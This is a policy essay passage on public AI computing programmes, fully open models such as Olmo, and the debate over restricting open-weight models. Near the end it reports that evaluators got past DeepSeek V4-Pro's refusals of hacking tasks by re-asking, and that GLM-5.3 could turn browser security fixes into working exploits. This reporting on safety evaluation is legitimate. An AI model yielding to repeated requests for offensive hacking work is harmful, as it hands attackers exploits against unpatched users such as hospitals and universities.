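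The Senate version would have NAIRR offer structured access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. This could help people who study models, depending on how deep the access went. The House version would fund NAIRR with donations from federal agencies and companies rather than new appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. That would make NAIRR permanent but leave it dependent on the companies whose models researchers want to examine. Stanford HAI (2025) asked the government to put NAIRR into law and fully fund it, which seems right, because a permanent programme without its own budget could do very little for researchers.

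### Other public programmes

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed agreements to take part, so the mission can offer their models as well as processors. Its main users are the national laboratories, and a university researcher usually needs a partner there or a grant from one of the department's competitions to use it.

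New York's Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions. It could run several copies of a trillion-parameter model, but demand for its first machine far exceeded supply. California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, a consortium is to design a public computing cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the work receives separate funding.

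The UK and the European Union have built larger machines. The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 H100-generation GPUs, four times as many as the five NAIRR sites combined. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, helped pay for JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 GPUs of the same generation. EuroHPC also supports a network of "AI factories" that give researchers and companies computing time and technical help.

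| Programme | Main users | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Researchers at eligible US organisations | Processors, plus donated access to company models |
| Genesis Mission | US national laboratories and their partners | Processors, plus company models through agreements |
| Empire AI | Member institutions in New York | Processors |
| CalCompute | Not settled | A plan for a public cluster |
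| UK AI Research Resource | Researchers in the UK | Processors |
| EuroHPC | Researchers and companies in participating countries | Processors |

The programmes that provide only processors suit people who study open models or train their own. A chemist who just wants to use the best available model would get little from them. Even the largest of these public computers has fewer GPUs than a single company cluster, and hundreds of unrelated projects share it.

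### Models that publish everything

Open weights let researchers examine a trained model but not the data it was trained on. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also publishes the training data, code and checkpoints for its Olmo models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes several studies that used them.

Arb Research and several universities investigated whether models score well on tests because the questions were in their training data. Searching the data for exact copies isn't enough, since a model can also learn from a paraphrase. The team used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions can make progress look greater than it is. They couldn't have determined which questions were in the data from open weights alone. Other researchers compared the knowledge cutoff dates that Olmo models give with the information the models actually rely on.

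Ai2 says a fully open model was essential to all the studies it describes. Ai2 is promoting its own work, but the claim is convincing for any study that has to connect a model's behaviour with particular training documents.

Fully open models are also small enough for universities to use. The largest Olmo 3 fits on one H100. Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer and released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and needs two H100s. But these models are weaker than the best open-weight ones, so researchers can't use them to study abilities that appear only in stronger models. They are most useful for studying how training shapes a model, where a complete training record matters more than strong performance.

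### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* counts nearly 150 companies among the signatories. Reports disagree about OpenAI's position. Swift wrote in August that neither OpenAI nor Google had signed, but both are on the longer list that IT-Online printed with the full letter. IT-Online's introduction to the letter describes OpenAI as lobbying for more restrictions.

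The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and protect customers from lock-in. They also say that closed models aren't automatically safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They admit that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask for restraint and want the government to give researchers more computing power.

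Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia gains customers if thousands of organisations run their own models, and Meta's free models have hurt its competitors. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, although OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms. These interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong, and universities do benefit in the ways it describes.

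The main argument for restricting open models is that developers lose control of them after release. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about what this means for defenders. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals. Universities are in a similar position because, although they have some of the best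 security researchers, they also have thousands of old computers that nobody updates promptly.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects a ban. He prefers controls on chips, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. The Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already own the computing power. That criticism is fair if only a rich company could afford to meet the testing rules, but a rule could avoid the problem by exempting small models such as Olmo and having a public institute test the large ones.

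The effect on universities would depend on what the government restricted. A limit on future releases would leave them with the models they had already downloaded. They could still use these to repeat old studies, but the models would fall further behind the frontier every month. A ban on Chinese models would do more immediate damage, because the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 in that data, while OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 140.8. The OpenAI model is eight months older and newer American open models exist, but a laboratory that had built its work on Kimi or GLM would have to start again with another model.
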